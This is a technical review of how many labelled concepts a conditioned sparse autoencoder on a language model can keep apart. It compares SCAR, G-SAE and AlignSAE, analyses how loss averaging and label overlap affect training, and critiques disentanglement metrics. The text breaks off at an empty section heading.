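# How many labelled concepts one sparse autoencoder can keep apart, and how relatedness between the concepts affects it

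## Sparse autoencoders, conditioned latents and the open question

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts a person can interpret. Normally, nobody decides beforehand what each part will stand for. Since 2024, some researchers have used labelled text to assign a few of the parts to concepts they choose, such as toxicity or Shakespearean style. They have shown that this works for one concept, and they report good results for small sets. Nobody has yet established how many concepts one autoencoder can keep apart this way, or whether it does worse when the concepts are related, as toxicity and insults are.

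### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for one token is a list of $d$ numbers, called an activation. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4096. In some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron, and early interpretability work tried to find out what each neuron represented.

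That approach was difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard term for this is polysemanticity (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. On this account, each concept corresponds to a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. Only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions,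 but with some interference, so that when one concept is present, the activation also looks slightly as though others were. This does little harm when concepts are rare, because overlapping ones seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

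Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of $-1/2$. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are $1$, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three concepts are present equally, their directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as when no concept is present, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Whether concepts can share a space therefore depends on which of them occur together, as well as on how many there are.

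Shi and colleagues also warn against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. If two concepts have directions at right angles to each other, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions still do not overlap. A test of whether two concepts interfere should therefore compare their directions.

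### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. The design in Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, has three steps:

$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(\mathbf{h})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

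Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation of one token. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, where $m$ is larger than $d$, and $\mathbf{h}$ holds one score for each row. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The result is $\mathbf{f}$, a list of $m$ values called latents, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero latent by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds the results and a constant term to produce $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ small. Older designs, which Shu and colleagues also describe, replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them towards zero.

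Each latent thus has two vectors, an encoder row that reads it from the activation and a decoder direction that writes it back. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary, $m$ is its width, and $k$ is the sparsity budget. In SCAR, $d$ is 4096, $m$ is 24,576 (six times $d$) and $k$ is 2048, so at most one latent in twelve is active on any token.

A latent's two vectors need not point in the same direction, so a latent can detect toxicity well and still write a direction that mixes toxicity with something else. This matters for steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activation to strengthen that concept in the model's output, or subtracts it to weaken it.

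### Why researchers condition latents

Neither the squared error nor the sparsity budget refers to any particular concept. Someone who wants a toxicity latent has to train the autoencoder first, then search its thousands of latents with labelled text, and may not find a good one. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which autoencoders with the same data, architecture and target layer learned different features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) traces the difficulty to a 2019 result about autoencoders in general, that the latents are not guaranteed to match the true underlying factors unless the designer builds in assumptions about how the data were generated.

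Even when the model represents a concept, an ordinary autoencoder may spread it across several latents. In 2025 experiments by Härle and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder needed 41 latents on average to classify the test concepts as accurately as a conditioned autoencoder did with one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used probes limited to a few latents at a time and similarly found that a single latent was often not enough, even for fairly simple concepts.

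Concepts that tend to occur together can instead end up sharing latents. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which concerns image generators, explains that training can favour this because shared latents preserve the reconstruction with fewer active latents. By that reasoning, an ordinary autoencoder might have one latent for rude text in general and no separate latents for toxicity and insults.

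Conditioning deals with this by reserving a latent for the concept before training starts. The researcher supplies text labelled for the concept and adds a term to the training loss that penalises any mismatch between the label and the value of the reserved latent, which is called a conditioned latent. The remaining latents, called free latents, are trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. The researcher then knows where to look for the concept, and conditioning needs no more labels than the search would have needed.

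A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to the activations to detect one named concept. Each probe is fitted separately, so adding another leaves the rest unchanged. Conditioned latents, by contrast, compete for the same $k$ places on each token, and their decoder directions have to reconstruct the same activation jointly, along with those of thousands of free latents. This raises the question of how many will fit, which does not arise for probes.

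### How the question arose

SCAR (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder) conditioned one latent on one concept and left the language model unchanged. After getting this to work, Härle and colleagues asked whether several features could be conditioned at once.

Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues took up the suggestion in *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their system, M-SCAR, conditions eight latents in one autoencoder attached to Llama 3 8B: one for toxicity, one for Shakespearean style and six for emotions. They report that it detects the concepts about as well as single-concept autoencoders do. They say they had not found the largest number of concepts that a single autoencoder can reliably disentangle before performance degrades, or investigated how the semantic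 relatedness of the concepts affects disentanglement.

Disentanglement here means that each concept has its own latent, which responds to no other concept. When disentanglement fails, the latent for one concept responds to text that carries only another, which is called cross-activation. Härle and colleagues (2025) conditioned latents for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information. They mention minor residual activations in semantically related neighbouring concepts as a limitation, a possible sign of cross-activation. They also combined toxicity and Shakespearean style in one autoencoder, but they describe these two concepts as completely unrelated, so this combination does not test whether one autoencoder can keep related concepts apart.

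M-SCAR does not separate the effect of the number of concepts from the effect of their relatedness either. Going from one concept to eight also added six emotions, which presumably resemble one another more than any of them resembles Shakespearean style. If the eight-concept autoencoder had done badly, that comparison could not have shown which change was responsible. Lack of capacity would be an unlikely cause at this scale, because in an autoencoder of SCAR's size, eight latents are 1/3,072 of the width and, even if all of them were active on the same token, 1/256 of the sparsity budget.

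No published experiment appears to have varied the number of conditioned concepts, or their relatedness, while holding everything else fixed. Both may make little difference at the sizes people use.

### Three ways in which concepts can be related

"Semantic relatedness" covers at least three different things, and toxicity and insult are a good pair to show them on.

The simplest is label overlap, meaning how often annotators mark both concepts on the same input. In an invented example, annotators mark 100 of 1,000 comments as toxic and 60 as insults, and every insult is also marked toxic. A latent that copied the toxicity label would agree with the insult label on 960 comments. The labels differ only on the 40 toxic comments that are not insults, such as threats or obscenities, so only those comments train the two latents to differ. SCAR's data has a similar problem. Many of its toxic examples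 are insults, so a latent trained on them may already be largely an insult latent.

Label overlap depends on the data, so a different collection of comments would change it. Coarse labelling increases the overlap. SCAR's toxicity labels apply to whole prompts, and when every token inherits the labels of its text, a comment with a threat in one sentence and an insult in the next has both labels on every token.

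Representational similarity is a fact about the language model. It measures how closely the directions of two concepts align in the model's activations, by their cosine. Write $\mathbf{u}_T$ and $\mathbf{u}_I$ for the directions of toxicity and insult, both of length 1, and $a_T$ and $a_I$ for how strongly each is present. The encoder row $\mathbf{w}_T$ of the toxicity latent then gives the score

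$$\mathbf{w}_T \cdot \mathbf{x} = a_T\,(\mathbf{w}_T \cdot \mathbf{u}_T) + a_I\,(\mathbf{w}_T \cdot \mathbf{u}_I) + \text{the rest}$$

in which the middle term is what Shi and colleagues call cross-talk. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8 and the encoder row points straight along $\mathbf{u}_T$, an insult direction at strength 1 adds 0.8 to the toxicity score. Training can tilt the row away from $\mathbf{u}_I$ until the cross-talk vanishes. But a row of length 1 tilted that far picks up at most 0.6 of the toxicity signal, while everything else in the activation disturbs it as much as before. Separation is still possible at a high cosine, then, though it costs some sensitivity.

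Concepts can be highly similar even if their labels don't overlap. In Härle and colleagues' personal-information data, each label applies to a single word. A phone number and an IP address are different words with different labels, but both are mostly digits, so a model may well represent them similarly.

The remaining relation is containment, where one concept is a special case of another. On the usual understanding, every insult is toxic, but a threat is toxic without being an insult. Unlike cosine similarity, containment is asymmetric, and it changes what counts as a mistake. A toxicity latent should respond to insults, and this isn't cross-activation because every insult is also toxic. It is still an error for an insult latent to respond to a threat. The requirement that a latent respond to no other concept is clear for toxicity and Shakespearean style, but it needs restating before anyone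 can apply it to toxicity and insult.

Härle and colleagues met a similar problem in 2025, when conditioning improved their scores much less for toxicity than for personal information. They suspect that toxicity is too complex for a single latent to isolate, and suggest splitting it into sub-concepts such as hate speech or profanity. Anyone who does this but also keeps the general toxicity latent will have several containing pairs in one autoencoder, with heavily overlapping labels and quite possibly similar directions. If the toxicity latent and one of its sub-concept latents then fire on the same comments, that alone will not show which of the three relations is responsible, or whether anything has gone wrong.

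## How several concepts are conditioned in one autoencoder

SCAR and its successors differ in where the label term of the training loss acts and in whether one concept's term depends on the other concepts' latents. These choices determine where concepts can interfere with each other. One common choice also weakens the training of each concept as the number of concepts grows, regardless of the autoencoder's capacity.

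### SCAR: a classifier inside the autoencoder

SCAR conditions one latent. The label term acts on that latent's encoder score, $h_0 = \mathbf{w}_0 \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_0$, before TopK and ReLU. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that number and the label $y$, which is 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text:

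$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\big[\,y \log \sigma(h_0) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(h_0))\,\big]$$

The first term applies only to toxic texts and is large when $\sigma(h_0)$ is near 0. The second applies only to harmless texts and is large when $\sigma(h_0)$ is near 1. Training minimises this loss together with the reconstruction error.

On its own, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss of logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, so a linear probe fitted to the same labels could end up with the same weights as SCAR's reserved encoder row. But SCAR's score also passes through TopK and ReLU to the decoder, so the reserved latent takes part in reconstruction. Classification and reconstruction are compatible here because $\sigma(h_0)$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $h_0$ is positive, which is also when ReLU outputs a nonzero value.

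### G-SAE: an average over a block of latents

G-SAE (Guided Sparse Autoencoder), which Härle and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this to $C$ concepts by reserving the first $C$ latents. It also replaces ReLU with the sigmoid, $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\text{TopK}(\mathbf{h}))$, which puts the latents on the same scale as the labels. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big[\,y_i \log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\,\big]$$

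The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, divided by the size of the activation to make it comparable with the second part. The second part is SCAR's cross-entropy, averaged over the concepts. The two parts have equal weight by default. In earlier tests, Härle and colleagues found that giving the labels more weight made the latents more interpretable but slightly worsened reconstruction.

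G-SAE applies its label term to $f_i$, after TopK. TopK replaces the score of any latent outside the top $k$ with a constant, which has no gradient. As the formulas are written, the label term therefore cannot adjust a concept's encoder row on tokens where the concept's latent is outside the top $k$. If the toxicity latent falls outside the top $k$ on a toxic token, SCAR's loss would correct the row but G-SAE's would not. This cannot have been a severe problem in practice, because the reserved latent was the most informative one for all 26 concepts that Härle and colleagues tested.

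The label term also leaves little room for a latent to show how strongly a concept is present. According to Härle and colleagues' project page, it pushes the latent towards 1 when the concept is present and towards 0 otherwise. Their toxicity data has graded scores, but they split these at 0.5, so a comment rated 0.51 gets the same label as one rated 0.99. If the latent matches its label, the decoder adds the same vector for both comments, and the free latents have to supply the difference. G-SAE's loss doesn't prevent the free latents from encoding toxicity itself as well.

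### AlignSAE: competing slots and a barrier against leakage

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) address that leakage directly in *AlignSAE*. Their concepts are kinds of factual relation, such as birth city or employer. They invented 1,000 people with six facts each and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer questions about them. They conditioned one latent, or "slot", for each of the six relations. For "Where was Jane Doe born?", the birth-city slot should be active and the other five should not.

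The autoencoder reads GPT-2's activation at the last token of the question, just before the answer. It has 10,000 free latents besides the six slots, and it uses ReLU with a penalty on the size of the free latents in place of TopK. Training starts with 100 passes over the data without labels. Another 500 passes follow, with the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$$

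The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ uses the labels. It first converts the slot values into shares that add up to 1, an operation called a softmax, and then penalises a low share for the correct slot $r$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log p_r$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ penalises statistical dependence between slots and free latents. The detailed version in the paper's appendix sums the squared covariances over all pairs of one slot and one free latent. It has no term for pairs of slots, so only the softmax works to keep two conditioned concepts apart.

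The value loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ tests whether a slot helps to predict the answer. In the appendix version, a small network for each relation takes the correct slot's value, a single number, and predicts the answer's first token. Yang and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that each slot predicts the actual answer and not just the relation. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because in one of their tests the value loss ended at 3.41, about as uncertain as a guess among 30 equally likely tokens.

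They also removed the terms one at a time. For each version, the table shows how often the correct slot was the most active on questions with phrasings not used in training, where chance is 0.167. It also shows how often they could swap the answer. To do this, they added the decoder direction of a different slot to GPT-2's activation, and they counted a success if the model gave that person's answer for the other relation. Each swap figure is for the strength that worked best.

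| Training loss | Correct slot most active | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| Without alignment loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Without decorrelation penalty | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| Without value loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Removing the labels has the expected effect, since nothing then ties a relation to a particular slot. Without the decorrelation penalty, the slots still identify the relation in most cases, but adding their decoder directions hardly ever changes the answer as intended. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage, meaning that free latents can also encode the relation, so the slot's own direction does not have to encode it.

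The last row is hard to explain because the alignment loss still directly rewards making the correct slot the most active, yet accuracy is close to chance, even on the training questions. This looks more like an optimisation failure than evidence that slots need a value loss, and G-SAE works without one.

The label-free first stage seems to matter for the free latents but hardly at all for tying concepts to slots. The correct slot was most active on 97.0% of held-out questions without that stage and 95.4% with it. Skipping it, however, raised the reconstruction error by 61% and made the free latents highly redundant. Härle and colleagues also conditioned an existing autoencoder after its ordinary training, using a few million tokens, compared with 8.5 billion for the original training.

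### Where concepts meet under separate losses

In SCAR and G-SAE, each concept has its own binary loss. Leaving TopK aside, the label gradient on the encoder row of concept $i$ is proportional to $(f_i - y_i)\,\mathbf{x}$, where $f_i$ is the concept's latent, $y_i$ is its label and $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. No other concept's latent appears in this gradient, so each row is fitted as a separate logistic regression. If the autoencoder were trained on the label losses alone, a researcher could add an insult latent without changing what the toxicity latent learns, apart from the effect of averaging. This would hold even though the two concepts are related, and the toxicity row would respond to insults only if doing so helped predict the toxicity labels.

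But the latents also have to reconstruct the activation together. Write $\mathbf{d}_T$ and $\mathbf{d}_I$ for the decoder directions of toxicity and insult. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the toxicity latent is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_r}{\partial f_T} = \frac{2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}\;\mathbf{d}_T \cdot (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x})$$

and since $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ includes $f_I\,\mathbf{d}_I$, the gradient includes a term proportional to $f_I\,(\mathbf{d}_T \cdot \mathbf{d}_I)$. If the two directions are at right angles, this term is zero. If they point in similar directions, an active insult latent already supplies part of what the toxicity latent would have written, and the reconstruction error then pushes the toxicity latent down. On a toxic insult, the labels require both latents to be on while reconstruction may favour having only one of them on. This conflict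 is a real interaction between related concepts, and its size depends on the overlap of the decoder directions.

One result from Härle and colleagues suggests that conditioning an autoencoder on more concepts may increase its reconstruction error. Conditioning an existing autoencoder on either toxicity or Shakespearean style alone raised the error from 0.002 to 0.003, while conditioning it on the 24 kinds of personal information raised it to 0.008. However, the personal-information data is a different kind of text, full of names and numbers, so the larger increase may not be due to the number of concepts.

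The conditioned latents also compete for the $k$ places that TopK allows. This hardly matters when $k$ is 2,048, but *ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) fine-tuned a public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B with a $k$ of 50, where 24 active latents would take nearly half the places. The competition would affect related concepts sooner than unrelated ones, because related concepts are more often present on the same token.

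All the concepts in one autoencoder also have to share a layer of the language model. For steering, Härle and colleagues used block 11 of Llama 3 8B for toxicity and block 3 for Shakespearean style, and when they combined the two they used block 11 for both. The SCAR model released by AIML-TUDA, a machine-learning group at TU Darmstadt, uses block 25. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found that the correct slot was the most active one on 24% of test questions at the first layer and on all of them at layer 6. A concept could therefore do worse in a shared autoencoder than in its own just because the shared layer suits it less well.

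### Competition through a softmax

With AlignSAE's softmax, the label gradient on slot $i$ is $p_i - y_i$. When exactly one concept is present, the softmax outputs $p_i$ and the labels $y_i$ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero across the slots. The label loss therefore makes the concepts compete directly, even without the reconstruction loss, because it pushes the correct slot up by as much as it pushes the other slots down in total.

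A softmax can help with related concepts, as long as only one of them can apply. Adding the same amount to every slot doesn't change the softmax's output, so evidence that two concepts share doesn't affect the choice between them. With phone numbers and IP addresses, for example, a softmax would train the latents on how the two kinds of digit string differ. In AlignSAE, a person's employer and work city are correlated, as Yang and colleagues point out, but a question asks for only one of them. For two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor?", they kept the labels exclusive by training one slot for each step of the answer.

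Toxicity and insult don't fit the pattern because a comment can be both. A label that names only one of them pushes the other latent down on a text where it should be active. Splitting the label equally avoids this, but the optimal share for each is then 0.5, so adding an insult to a toxic text would lower its toxicity share from 1 to 0.5 even though the text is no less toxic. Harmless comments need an extra "none of these" slot, because the shares must add up to 1 even when no concept is present. Separate binary losses are the correct choice for concepts that overlap or contain one another.

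With more concepts, the correct slot also needs a larger value to reach the same softmax share. ReLU keeps the inactive slots at zero, but each still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. With one active slot of value $f$, the share of the correct concept is at most $e^f/(e^f + C - 1)$, where $C$ is the number of concepts. A share of 0.95 requires a value of about 4.6 with six concepts and about 7.4 with the 91 relations of AlignSAE's largest test. This growth is only logarithmic, so it is unlikely to limit the number of concepts in practice.

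In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) drop the classification loss. They work with text prompts for an image generator and give each concept a block of ten latents. The block takes the same learned values for every prompt that contains the concept and is zero for all others. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct the prompt's internal representation. Cross-activation cannot occur during training because the labels fix which blocks are on.

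Related concepts can still interfere in the decoder. If two concepts always occur together and their blocks add vectors $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ to the reconstruction, the data determine only the sum $\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2$, and every way of dividing it between the blocks gives the same error. If every insult is toxic but some toxic texts are not insults, the toxic texts without insults determine the toxicity vector, and the insult vector becomes whatever an insult adds to toxicity. This is a sensible meaning for the insult block, but it is not the whole direction of insult. El Harzli and colleagues tested two concepts that exclude each other, brown hair and blond hair. They swapped brown for blond and judged the hair colour correct in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though they report that an edit sometimes changed other parts of the image.

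### Dilution: the cost of averaging

G-SAE divides the label term by the number of concepts, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. For a latent within the top $k$, $f_i = \sigma(h_i)$, and the gradient of the label term on its score is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{f_i - y_i}{f_i(1-f_i)}\cdot f_i(1-f_i) = \frac{f_i - y_i}{C}$$

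The first factor, $(f_i - y_i)/(f_i(1-f_i))$ divided by $C$, is the derivative of the cross-entropy, and the second is the derivative of the sigmoid. Suppose the toxicity latent has the value 0.3 on a toxic token. If toxicity is the only concept, the gradient is $-0.7$. If it is one of 24 concepts, the gradient is $-0.029$, although the latent's error is the same.

The reconstruction error is not divided by $C$, so its pull on the same encoder row stays at full strength. When training settles, the two gradients on the row cancel on average. If $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the average reconstruction gradient on the row, then

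$$\text{mean}\big[(f_i - y_i)\,\mathbf{x}\big] = -\,C\,\mathbf{g}_i$$

so with 24 concepts, the same pull from reconstruction is balanced only when the left-hand side, which measures how far the latent departs from its labels, is 24 times as large. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient to a standard size, does not remove the effect, because it leaves the ratio between the two parts as it was.

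This dilution does not depend on the autoencoder's width or sparsity budget. Summing the losses instead of averaging them, or equivalently multiplying the weight of the label term by $C$, removes it. A researcher who adds concepts without raising the weight also weakens the training signal for each concept, and may mistake undertrained latents for a full dictionary. How much this matters in practice is unclear. The 24 personal-information latents gained more from conditioning than the single toxicity latent did, so a 24-fold dilution evidently does not rule out good results, at least where the labels are precise. AlignSAE's softmax avoids the dilution because its gradient, $p_i - y_i$, has no factor of $1/C$.

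### Fewer positive examples and noisier labels

Adding concepts usually also means that each one is present in a smaller share of the data. If 24 concepts are equally common and never occur together, each is present in 1/24 of the inputs, whereas a single concept might be present in half of them. At the start of training, when a latent's value is about 0.5 everywhere, each positive example pushes the latent's score up by 0.5, or by 0.5/24 if the loss is averaged over the 24 concepts. Over a batch of $B$ inputs, the total upward push is $B/4$ for the single concept and $B/1152$ for each of the 24, which is 288 times smaller. Averaging accounts for a factor of 24, and the scarcity of positive examples accounts for the remaining factor of 12.

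Härle and colleagues compensate for such imbalance by oversampling, or repeating the rarer examples. This gives a rare concept's latent more positive examples, but when two concepts are related, it can also shrink the share of the data that separates them. In the earlier invented example, the toxicity and insult labels differed on 40 of 1,000 comments, or 4% of the data. If the researcher includes each of the 60 insults ten times, the dataset grows to 1,540 comments and the labels still differ on only 40, which is now 2.6%.

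Merging datasets causes a different problem, because texts from one dataset often have no labels for the concepts in another. If a researcher combines toxic comments with lines from Shakespeare and labels all the Shakespeare lines as non-toxic, the many insults in the plays become negative examples for toxicity.

Finally, labels that apply to whole texts add noise. Härle and colleagues give every token its text's label, arguing that tokens in a text often share its meaning and that unrelated tokens average out over a large dataset. This works for a word that is equally common in toxic and harmless texts, since its labels then carry no information about toxicity. But a word such as "you" won't average out if people use it more often when insulting someone.

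In the paper's examples, the conditioned toxicity latent is active throughout toxic sentences, even on harmless words, while the second most informative latent is active only on the swear words. Because the first latent was conditioned on whole texts, it detects toxic passages more than toxic words.

AlignSAE avoids this noise by using one token per question, and the labels in the personal-information data avoid it by marking single words. Both of these larger sets of concepts had cleaner labels than toxicity did, so comparing their results with those for toxicity does not isolate the effect of the number of concepts. The cleaner labels may have offset any harm from adding concepts.

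## How disentanglement is measured, and what related labels do to the scores

A conditioned latent can detect its concept poorly, share the concept with other latents, or respond to concepts that belong to other latents. Researchers have scores for each of these failures. But most of the scores also change when the labels of two concepts overlap more, even if the latents don't change. Some scores rise and others fall, so related concepts can appear either more or less disentangled than unrelated ones, depending on the score.

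### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle and colleagues introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) together with G-SAE. It assumes a test set in which half the texts carry the concept, so that guessing is right half the time. To score toxicity, they fit a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes/no questions, each about whether one latent exceeds some threshold. The latent in the first question is the most informative one, and the accuracy of that question alone is $a_0$. They then remove this latent, fit a new tree and record the accuracy of its first question, $a_1$. They also record $A_i$, the accuracy of the original tree as it draws on more latents, up to the number $n$ at which it is almost perfect. The score is

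$$\text{local} = 2\,(a_0 - a_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - a_0), \qquad \text{FMS} = a_0 \cdot \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

and for several concepts it is the average of their separate scores. A low $a_0$ means that no single latent detects the concept well. The local part is low when a second latent does almost as well as the best one, and the global part is low when a combination of latents does much better than the best one alone.

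The paper's worked example is a public autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with $a_0 = 0.75$, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. These values give $0.75 \times (0.10 + 0.79)/2 \approx 0.33$. The paper reports 0.34, presumably because it rounded the three inputs.

The global score of 0.79 is only slightly above the lowest value it could have had. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the average gain from extra latents is at most $1 - a_0$, and the global score can't be below $a_0$, here 0.75. The local score can't exceed $2(a_0 - 0.5)$, here 0.5. If the latents contain no information about the concept and accuracy stays at 0.5 however many of them the tree uses, the global score is a perfect 1 and FMS is 0.25, close to the 0.27 that ordinary autoencoders averaged in Härle and colleagues' tests. They also tried a harmonic mean of the local and global scores, which is low whenever either score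 is low, and the ordinary autoencoder's toxicity score dropped from 0.26 to 0.01. It is safer to read the three components separately than to rely on the total.

FMS also selects latents for a given concept, so it doesn't directly measure what else the best latent responds to. If the toxicity latent also fires on Shakespearean style, $a_0$ falls only if the non-toxic test texts include some in that style.

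### Scores from research on disentangled representations

Older disentanglement scores come from work on synthetic data, where the researcher knows the true factors behind each example. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the common ones on artificial latents built to be perfect, mixed or random, so any wrong result came from the score itself.

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) uses mutual information, $I(f; y)$, which measures how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about a label. With $C$ concepts,

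$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{I(f_{(1)}; y_j) - I(f_{(2)}; y_j)}{H(y_j)}$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(2)}$ are the two latents that are most informative about concept $j$, and $H(y_j)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of its label. Like the local part of FMS, it is low when a second latent carries nearly as much information about the concept as the first.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each concept with a different latent, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average correlation:

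$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{C}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\big|\,\text{corr}(y_j, f_{\pi(j)})\,\big|$$

The score is low when some concept has no good latent of its own. Latents left over after pairing don't count, so duplicates don't lower the score. *From Isolation to Entanglement* uses a looser version that takes the best latent for each concept separately, so two concepts can be credited with the same latent.

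DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the latents and records $R_{ij}$, the importance of latent $i$ for predicting concept $j$. Then

$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(R_{i,\cdot})}{\log C}, \qquad \text{Comp}_j = 1 - \frac{H(R_{\cdot,j})}{\log m}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a row or column after scaling it to sum to 1. The entropy is zero if all the importance sits in one place and largest if it is spread evenly. So $D_i$ is low when one latent serves several concepts, and $\text{Comp}_j$ is low when one concept is spread over several latents. Informativeness is the accuracy of the classifier, and it is low when the latents don't contain the concept at all. The overall scores are averages, with disentanglement and completeness weighted by importance.

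DCI's main advantage is that it measures these failures separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ordinary autoencoders had high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness, a contrast that a single combined score would have hidden. However, because DCI weights its averages by importance, disentanglement and completeness leave out any concept that no latent represents. Only informativeness shows that such concepts are missing, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the other two scores can both approach 1 without them.

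### Mean activations, and what a mean conceals

The most direct way to look for cross-activation is to compute a matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ is the mean value of latent $i$ over all test inputs with label $j$. If each latent responds only to its own concept and no input has two labels, the diagonal entries are high and the rest are close to zero. Unlike the single-number scores, this matrix shows which concepts interfere with each other.

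Härle and colleagues made one for their 24 kinds of personal information. In it, the residual activations they list as a limitation appear between neighbours such as given name and last name, while words without personal information activated none of the latents. Label overlap can't be the cause, because each word has only one label here. The cause might be ambiguity, since a word like "Thomas" can be either kind of name and a weak response from both latents would then be reasonable.

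A mean of 0.2 can come from a value of 0.2 on every input, or from a value of 1 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest. If an alarm goes off whenever the latent exceeds 0.5, the first case never causes a false alarm and the second causes one on every fifth input. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore compare whole distributions. Let $p_{ij}$ be the distribution of latent $i$'s values on inputs with concept $j$, and $\bar p_i$ the average of these distributions over the concepts. Their separability score is

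$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p_i) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j} H(p_{ij})}{\log_2 C}}$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. On a dataset with 14 topic classes, the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, averaged 0.405, and the latents of an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.680.

A latent can have high separability without being disentangled in the sense used here. For example, a latent that is always near 0.3 on insults and near 0.9 on threats has a separability of 1 for that pair, but it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues take the opposite view in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They reduce every latent to on or off, which penalises a latent with several meaningful levels. Their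 choice suits conditioned latents better, because a conditioned latent must stay off for other concepts.

### A perfect autoencoder with a poor score

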